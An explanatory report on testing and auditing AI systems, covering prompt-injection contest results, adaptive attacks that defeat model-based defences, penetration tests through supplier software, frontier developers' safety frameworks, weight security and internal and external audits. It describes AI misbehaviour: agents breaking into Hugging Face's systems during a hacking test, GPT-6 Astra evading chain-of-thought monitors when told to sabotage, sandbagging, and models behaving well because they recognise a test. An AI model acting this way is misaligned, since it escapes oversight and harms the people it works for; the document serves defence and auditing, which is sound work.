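Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, which is a reason for caution about a ranking that favours Claude and GPT models. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so the large differences between models are probably real. The absolute rates are less informative because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks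 that get only one turn.

The concealment rule applies to the shop, where an employee reviews each day's refunds. A successful attacker may have made the agent's summary look normal, so the employee should check the payment records instead of relying on the summary.

An earlier contest also found that agents are especially vulnerable to instructions in material from third parties. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The average success rate was 27.1% for attacks through third-party material and 5.7% for attacks that participants typed directly. The success rate for a selected set of the attacks approached 100% for most models within ten tries.

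### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are much better at resisting old attacks. In the reuse test in the table, attacks succeeded about a third as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from the Gray Swan contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

Kurakin and colleagues ran the agent swarm against four versions of Gemini and several models with downloadable weights. It still found attacks that worked, and they conclude that prompt injection remains a threat even to the most robust models. They had switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini, so the result is better evidence about the model than about Google's finished products. More capable attacking agents did better against every target. If that pattern continues, each new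 generation of models will also give attackers a better tool, and a good test result will soon be weak evidence that a system is secure.

Buyers also can't infer a model's security from its general ability. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash do well on general tests of ability, but Kurakin and colleagues found that their resistance to prompt injection was remarkably low. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between ability and resistance, which could have been due to chance. The model's family and training seemed to matter more.

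### Deciding what counts as a success

Researchers use different denominators to calculate attack success rates. In the Gray Swan contest, participants could try an attack many times and submit only the promising results for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

The attack success rate can also be calculated per scenario. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of attempts, but they found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Kurakin and colleagues also count by scenario, so they score a scenario as a success for the attacker even if a swarm fails a thousand times before succeeding once. The shop can use the rate per attempt to estimate losses from careless, high-volume fraud, but it needs the rate per scenario to assess the risk from an attacker who will keep trying.

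A person or a program also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The contest used ordinary code to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model to grade how well the agent's reply hid it. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool a grading model as well as the target, and they checked their own successes by hand. Judging is easier for the shop because it can check whether money left the test payment account.

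### What a clean result allows

Suppose the shop improves its agent, and the testers' next 300 emails all fail. The emails' true success rate is probably not zero. The shop can be 95% confident only that it is below about 1%, which is 3 divided by 300, the same calculation used for the phone company's chatbot.

| Attempts with no success | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that limit |
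|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |

Whether a 1% limit on the attack success rate is acceptable depends on how many attacks arrive. If each success costs the shop $40,000, the expected loss from 20 attacks a year is at most $8,000. With 10,000 attacks a year, the shop could expect up to 100 successes and a loss of $4 million. The $2,000 daily cap on automatic refunds would reduce that loss to at most $200,000, provided that the employee who reviews the refunds notices each theft. The shop can't estimate its losses from the success rate alone, so it should also count the suspicious emails it receives.

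### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the bound

The 1% limit depends on the assumptions that each future attack has the same chance of success as the test attacks and that one attack's result does not affect the next. These assumptions are reasonable for random faults, but an attacker will change an email that fails and resend one that works.

The Gray Swan results differ greatly from what the assumptions predict. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 each. If participants had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Participants' uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much easier to break than others. A test that happened to sample the hard ones would have made the model look safer than it was.

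Successes also came in clusters. Dziemian and colleagues identified 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Once somebody finds an attack like this, the average success rate of earlier attempts no longer predicts how often it will work. The shop might therefore see no successes in 10,000 attacks if nobody finds a working email, or thousands if somebody does.

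Nasr and colleagues argue that testing cannot prove a defence robust and that the most a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. A useful report therefore describes the effort behind the result. The shop would learn more from "Two testers who knew the full design spent ten days and got no money out" than from "0 out of 300".

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets from a model. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with its default safety settings, revealed every secret. The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with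 no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

Dividing 3 by 15,000 would give a limit of 0.02%, but that figure is unreliable because the attacks were not independent. The better reason for confidence is that ordinary code applies its rules whatever an attacker writes. However, a filter catches only what it is written to detect, so one that searches replies for secrets would not stop a fraudulent refund. The equivalent protection against fraudulent refunds is the cap in the payment software.

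### Testing the software around the model

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into computer systems through any weakness the testers can find. For an AI system, it should cover the ordinary software around the model, including logins, databases and suppliers' products. Sending hostile prompts to the refund agent would not reveal a weak password on the payment account.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). The agents exploited third-party software of the kind most companies use for sales, human resources and IT, and did not attack Anthropic's Claude models. Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for every American company. According to its draft report, the agents reached data including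 salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its systems, which held business contact information and some basic account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

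Cathedral was working under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, and it and Anthropic disagree about whether it followed the rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it did and of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with best practice in security research.

Both companies have an interest in their own version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. The Washington Post asked an outsider, Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to read the draft report. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that, although every company struggles with the risks of connected third-party software, Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*,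 2026, a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting).

The two accounts agree on the route into the systems, which is the most important point for anyone planning a test. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Anthropic also said that the researchers had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. If so, the 12 hours understate the total effort, and a test limited to Anthropic's own software could have ended after those days with no problems reported, while the route through its suppliers stayed open.

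### Repair and retest

After a test, the organisation fixes the flaws the testers found and asks them to try again. With ordinary software, the supplier often makes the repair. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic switched off the affected business software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. A supplier's confirmation is useful, but repeating the same attack gives better evidence that the fix works.

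Weaknesses in a model are harder to repair, because a reworded attack may get past any new training. Nasr and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but an attack that adapted to the model succeeded 96% of the time. The shop's testers should therefore retest with new variations of the original email as well as the email itself.

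They should also repeat each attack several times, because an attack that once worked may fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same unrepaired models, many failed. If an email fools the refund agent half the time and a repair does nothing, the email still has a 50% chance of failing in a single retest, and the shop might conclude that the repair had worked. The chance of the email failing five times in a row is only about 3%.

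The retest should also include genuine complaints, because a filter strict enough to stop every hostile email may also block emails from customers whose parcels never arrived. The attack success rate does not measure these errors.

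## How the developers of the most capable models assess and check themselves

The online shop rents the model behind its refund agent from an AI firm. The shop's testers can find out whether the agent pays fraudsters, but not how well the firm guards the model's weights or why it judged the model safe to release. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, make these judgements themselves, usually under a safety framework. This is a published policy that sets out which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what safeguards each one requires.

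Some developers have no such policy. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The index urges the other four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

### From a capability threshold to a release

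A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. Staff evaluate each new model against the thresholds. If the model reaches one, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, write up the evidence, and decide whether to keep training the model, whether to let employees use it and whether to release it. The decisions before release matter because someone can steal an unreleased model, and a model that acts on its own can do damage from inside the company.

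OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with its GPT-6 Astra model. The company's Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one whose owner has added protections and closed unnecessary ways in.

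OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but while it was still testing Astra, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model rated Critical.

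OpenAI was already tightening its procedures because its agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved in that break-in.

| Decision | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Keep training | Paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back larger runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under new security rules |
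| Use inside the company | Encrypted saved copies of the model, required it to pass tests of its behaviour first, restricted early use, and monitored all work in which it used tools |
| Release | Trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, added monitors that can stop a task, and limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers |

OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating, and published its evidence the same day in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results and safeguards. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to explain how some tests related to the model's training, and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

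Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use such evidence to support their judgement of how much danger remains. Anthropic's pilot report in 2025 covered the risk of sabotage, in which its models would work against the company or its users.

The evidence that Astra is dangerous is stronger than the evidence that its safeguards are adequate. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past other safeguards, such as programs that scan for misuse. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but *Path to Astra* does not state a minimum refusal rate for release.

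One of those layers, the monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), also has a known weakness. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this text better than Sol did, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also reports that, when not asked to break security rules, Astra does so less often than Sol. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable result, but it both found the weakness and decided that it was tolerable.

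### Who decides, and what triggers a safeguard

The three leading developers have broadly similar frameworks, but differ in who makes the final decision and in what they promise about outside checks.

| Developer | Who decides | What triggers stronger safeguards | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer | Capability thresholds, mostly described in words | Commits to third-party audits |
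| OpenAI | Company leaders, who can overrule an internal Safety Advisory Group | High calls for safeguards before release, and Critical for safeguards during development too | Uses many outside testers, but the index wants thresholds that outsiders can enforce |
| Google DeepMind | Executives; it is unclear who else could stop a release | "Critical capability levels", which the index wants made measurable | The index recommends that it establish an independent audit |

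The index graded the three companies' frameworks B-, C+ and C. The facts behind the grades are more useful than the grades, which readers may want to treat as the opinion of informed critics because the Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for selling it. This arrangement has some justification, because executives answer for the whole company and an advisory group can be wrong or too cautious. But an advisory group that executives can overrule is a weak restraint when a launch is worth billions and the evidence is ambiguous, which is the situation the group exists for. The index recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule their advisory group. A milder remedy would be to require executives to explain each decision to overrule the group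 to the board in writing.

Vague thresholds give executives more discretion. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how well protected a "hardened" target has to be. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could argue over either word. OpenAI chose the stricter rating for Astra, but another company, or OpenAI itself under more pressure, could read similar evidence differently. All three developers have also weakened earlier promises to pause development.

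In July, the index also criticised OpenAI for assessing the risks of internal use after employees had begun using a model widely. The tests that Astra had to pass before it was used internally address that problem, whether or not the index prompted them.

### An outside test of the Critical rating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence on the rating three months later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI range, a small company network with weak defences.

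AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Range designers normally leave a route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers of the Zero Energy range left no such route and put the network through a security review. A model that got in would therefore have found a weakness the designers had missed.

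GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). If each of its runs had the same independent chance of success, 12 successes out of 12 would put that chance above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

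AISI considers the result to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It fits the second part of the definition well, since the models worked out an attack on a protected network without human help. But all 12 runs were against one network, so they don't show how the models would do against others. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

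The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, and its conclusion seems to differ from AISI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than AISI's network, but the comparison depends on what "hardened" means, and the term is not defined.

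Irregular's scores also help to interpret AISI's result. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, Sol scored 94% and Astra 100%, but on Zero Energy, Sol scored zero and Astra got full marks. Irregular's tasks had probably become too easy to show the difference between the models, which is a risk for any developer that judges a new model by old tests. On evasion, however, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. If these tasks measure how well a model avoids detection, a network with alert defenders might have held out better than AISI's did.

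AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. This is the right way to test a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model could do if its safeguards failed or somebody stole it. The result therefore supports OpenAI's rating but not its decision to release, because a more capable model needs more effective safeguards, which the test did not assess. The result also came too late to affect the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

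### Protecting the weights

Refusals and monitors don't help once somebody has stolen a model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the monitors and retrain it to stop refusing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
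|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

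A company at level 3 has to assume that one of its own employees may try to steal the weights, so it can't let any individual copy them alone. RAND thought in 2024 that developers could not reach level 5 without help from governments.

Developers describe their security in ways that are hard to compare. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND levels for particular thresholds, such as level 2 for a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These are goals rather than statements of what the company has achieved. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4. It designed them to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs, but not the most sophisticated states or insiders, which puts the claim near RAND's level 3. OpenAI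 lists measures for Astra such as encryption, isolation and stricter access, but does not give a level.

Outsiders can confirm little of this. Developers publish security certificates, which show that somebody examined their ordinary security controls but not which of the attackers RAND describes they could stop. A test provides evidence only about attackers like the testers. Cathedral failed to reach Anthropic's weights, according to Anthropic, but that does not show that a state would fail. Developers also cannot publish every detail of their defences, because the details would help a thief.

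The Zero Energy result also complicates RAND's scale, which measures attackers by their people and money. A run that cost $168 is within a level 1 amateur's budget, yet it compromised a network that had passed a security review. AISI's conditions favoured the attacker, and developers guard their weights more closely than an ordinary company guards its network. Still, if thieves can get models like Astra without safeguards, developers may need a defence built for ten skilled people to stop one person using such a model.

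### The three lines

Internal auditors can check much of what outsiders can't, because they already work inside the company's security perimeter. The profession dates from the 1930s, and internal audit units are now standard in banks, listed companies and public bodies.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, divides responsibility for risk into three lines. A hypothetical division of duties for monitoring Astra inside OpenAI can illustrate how they would work.

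| Line | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Own the risk and run the controls | Engineers build the monitor and respond to its alerts |
| Second | Set the rules and oversee the first line | A risk team decides what the monitor must cover and reviews the weekly figures |
| Third | Check the work of both | Auditors test whether the monitor covers everything and whether the risk team would notice a gap |

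The third line, internal audit, is useful even though the second already checks the first. The risk team helped to design the monitoring and reports to the same executives as the engineers, so if it approved a bad rule, it is poorly placed to discover the mistake. The head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board.

Jonas Schuett proposed this model for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), arguing that it would expose risks that no team was covering and help the board oversee management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued for the third line, internal audit. A board hears about safety mainly from the executives it is meant to supervise, and auditors would give it another source. They could also be a contact for whistleblowers.

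*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed design. It is partly for companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assign responsibility for giving the board assurance about severe risks. The White House accord also calls for internal teams and board committees.

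Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was yet checking whole companies in this way. Developers hired outsiders to test particular models and obtained security certifications, but the risks from using unreleased models internally mostly went unexamined.

The auditors' work can be divided into three kinds. Model audits check, for example, whether the developer's tests detect dangerous abilities. Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as access to the weights and responses to incidents. Governance audits check whether the right people make decisions with the right information. They are the cheapest kind, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. For example, in 2017 Equifax, an American credit-rating company, had written policies and a list of its risks, but it left a known security flaw unrepaired and attackers exploited it.

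To check OpenAI's statement that it monitors all tool-using work with Astra, an auditor should get her list of jobs from the system that allocates computing power. The monitoring team's own list would leave out any job the team had missed. If she picks 60 jobs at random and finds that the monitor covered them all, she can be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 5% of jobs. This is the same rule of three applied to the shop's hostile emails, but it is more reliable here because a random sample of past jobs doesn't adapt to the auditor. She could also stage a harmless violation and time how long a person takes to stop the job.

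### The annual plan and a finding

Auditors can't examine everything, so each year the chief audit executive proposes a plan and the board approves it. To draw up the plan, Gomez and colleagues recommend starting from a harm, such as a criminal using the model for a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditors trace the steps that would lead to it and identify the controls that could interrupt them. They then give priority to the controls where the most risk remains. Part of an illustrative plan looks like this:

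| Quarter | What the auditors examine | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether tests for dangerous hacking ability work | 100 |
| 2 | Whether the programs that block harmful replies work | 100 |
| 3 | Whether the company can respond to an incident | 80 |

These three audits would take 280 days, more than one full-time auditor could work in a year. The plan leaves out the weights and the decision to release.

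An annual plan can also go out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that criminals carried out with its models. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that developers revise the plan during the year, for example every quarter, and add urgent reviews when something unexpected happens. An urgent review takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its Critical rating, so auditors would have had to begin when the company first suspected that the model might reach the Critical threshold.

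The same paper gives an example of a finding. The auditors discover that a company's logs don't keep enough of each conversation for staff to investigate misuse, and that the company deleted important data under its normal rules before an investigation could begin. They rate the problem as medium and explain that, as a result, staff can't establish the cause and the misuse may happen again. They recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management agrees to make changes, subject to legal review, and the audit report names the team responsible and a deadline.

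The finding stays open until the auditors have evidence that the repair works. They should try to retrieve some conversations that the company flagged two months earlier. A new written policy isn't enough, because the old logs may have failed under a good policy. If management refuses to fix the problem, the chief audit executive can take the dispute to the board.

### Where internal audit can fail

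Internal auditors and the people they examine have the same employer. Reporting to the board protects auditors from retaliation by a head of research, but their salaries, and perhaps their shares, still depend on the company's success. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see the work as "marking one's own homework". Banks rely on internal audit despite this problem, but they also have government supervisors and outside auditors, so their experience only partly supports relying on it in an AI company.

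Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so the obvious recruits are the company's own safety researchers, who might then have to audit controls they helped design. A waiting period before they examine their former team's work would reduce this conflict but make the shortage worse. Hiring an outside firm to do all the work would bring in experienced auditors, but they would know less about how the company operates, and the company would have to share more secrets with them.

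Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists for particular audits, which lets the most sensitive material stay with employees. The arrangement can also change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The compromise seems sensible, but Gomez and colleagues rated the options using their own judgement, and no trial in a frontier developer supports their ratings.

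Management's influence over what auditors examine is a more serious weakness. The board approves the plan, but executives control the systems and documents that auditors need, and they can refuse access by citing the security of the weights, sometimes with good reason. But auditors who see only written procedures can judge how a control should work, not whether employees follow it. Boeing had written procedures for building the 737 MAX airliner, but auditors who looked at the work found that employees had systematically failed to follow them.

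Developers can reduce the security risk by letting auditors inspect sensitive material for a limited time, in a closed environment that records their activity. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to give only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not see. This warns the board, but the warning helps only if the board is willing to act. Schuett cautions that senior managers can capture an internal audit unit, and a board that defers to a powerful founder is unlikely to prevent it. The shop that rents the model would probably never learn of the dispute, because internal auditors report to the developer's board, not its customers.

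## How an outside audit is carried out

An outside audit could give a developer's customers, such as the online shop, an opinion from people who don't work for the developer. Insurers and governments could use it too. To form a useful opinion, the auditors need to see things that the developer keeps from the public.

Few outsiders have had that chance. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 companies typically hired evaluators under confidential contracts, each with its own terms. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, described how its members use outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues see the Forum's early guidance as progress, but they think that auditing in the full sense does not exist yet, and they propose creating it.

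The closest thing to an outside audit in practice is a series of reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR has been wary of the word "audit", and explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless count one of its reviews among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. Three of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, so this judgement is not fully independent, but METR described the review in enough detail for readers to judge for themselves.

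### Engagement, scope and criteria

An audit begins with an agreement on what the auditor will examine, what she may see, how long she has and who controls publication. A company can make a good result more likely by keeping the scope narrow. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined only whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of later models. The review did not cover people using the models to make weapons.

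Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk.

| Risk category | Example |
|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack |
| Unintended behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files |
| Information security | A thief copies the weights or users' data |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot |

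When compared with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, this list covered every entry that involved both frontier AI and significant harm. The comparison is reassuring about familiar harms but can't show whether the list covers harms that haven't happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out gradual changes, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

Under the proposal, the auditor would also examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find that a public chatbot is well controlled, while employees use an internal version with broader permissions and fewer filters. The company might loosen a filter after the test, or connect the model to tools that make otherwise harmless abilities dangerous. It might also protect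 its public product well but leave the servers that store the model's weights poorly secured.

To avoid such errors, the auditor examines the models and the software around them, the company's governance, and its computing hardware. Hardware records can help the auditor detect a large training run that nobody disclosed, because the run still takes up chips. If the company can't account for a tenth of its computing power, either it doesn't know what its staff are doing or it is hiding something. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went beyond public products with a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

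The auditor also needs criteria. She checks the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The company's own policy is not enough, because a company that promises little can easily pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to set their own measures, not just confirm those the company chose. In 2025 METR judged each of Anthropic's main claims on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. These separate judgments let readers see when a company has supported a believable conclusion with a weak argument.

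### Degrees of access

An auditor with query-only, or "black-box", access sends text to a model and reads the replies. Broader black-box access also lets the auditor compare several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch off the filters that block harmful requests. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internals, and "white-box" access covers all of them, including the weights.

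The extra access matters most when the replies are misleading. A model might do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and an auditor with query-only access cannot distinguish this from inability. An auditor who can examine the model's internals may be able to tell the difference. With partial access, the auditor can also compare statistical signatures to check that customers use the same model she tested.

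To find out whether executives ignored a warning from the security team, an auditor needs company records and the right to talk to staff, because even full access to the model would not show this. Useful records include decisions about releases, reports of past incidents and accounts of who used the computing power.

Companies have good reason to be careful with this material, because a leak could help criminals or competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only a few of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could analyse the material and summarise it for the auditors. Both sides would have to trust that system, which would be harder for the auditors if the company built it.

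For the 2025 review, Anthropic at first shared its draft with a small team at METR, who could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint chat channel. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much broader, "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have workspace in Anthropic's offices and use the company's equipment. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

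An auditor that holds several companies' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March somebody stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Working on the audited company's equipment reduces this danger because the secrets can stay with the company, but it may also let the company watch what the auditors examine.

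### Documents, interviews, logs and tests

Auditors usually start with documents. For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its risk report, an internal team's draft criticism of it, and samples of test data. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Such a penalty might teach a model to stop writing down its plans while still pursuing them, which would make the chain of thought poor evidence of what the model intends.

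Anthropic first told METR that training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report. Follow-up questions were useful here, but METR learned of the problem from the company and might never have known if Anthropic had repeated its first answer.

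Auditors can interview employees to test a company's written answers. METR asked to speak to employees who had not seen Anthropic's replies to the checklist and so couldn't repeat them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them, and other employees, in private. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. This is weak evidence, because one employee may not know about a problem in another team or may not want to mention it.

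System logs and other records made at the time are better evidence than people's recollections, provided that the auditor can get them. METR had only Anthropic's own estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR counted this estimate among the few unpublished facts that affected its conclusions, but could not verify it directly.

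An auditor relies least on what the company tells her when she runs her own tests. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring programs with its own collection of misbehaviour by AI models, but dropped the idea because the examples didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect. Later, in March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a similar result.

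### Findings, corrections and opinion

Before publishing, the auditor shows the company a draft of the findings so that the company can correct factual errors and fix what problems it can. In 2025 METR graded the issues it found in Anthropic's risk report by their effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one cast real doubt on a supporting claim, and a critical one would probably change the conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

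This exchange improves the company's work, but readers who see only the final version may think the company got it right first time. METR avoided this problem by publishing both sets of numbers. A company could also use its right of reply to soften the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct mistakes without gaining undue influence over the opinion. To check for such influence, the auditor could keep a list of every change the company requested and what she did about it.

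In the opinion, the auditor states its conclusion and reasons. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the two models was low, but it disagreed with part of the argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might not need to write down any reasoning for a simple deception, such as behaving well because it recognised a test. METR still thought serious hidden misbehaviour unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that would not apply to a much more capable model.

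### Publication, follow-up and expiry

The public usually gets less than the full report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary that states the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, with the reasons for those conclusions.

In 2025 Anthropic decided what to remove from its own risk report and asked METR to comment publicly on its choices. The deletions covered how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR found the deletions small, accurately marked and on balance justified. Under their confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

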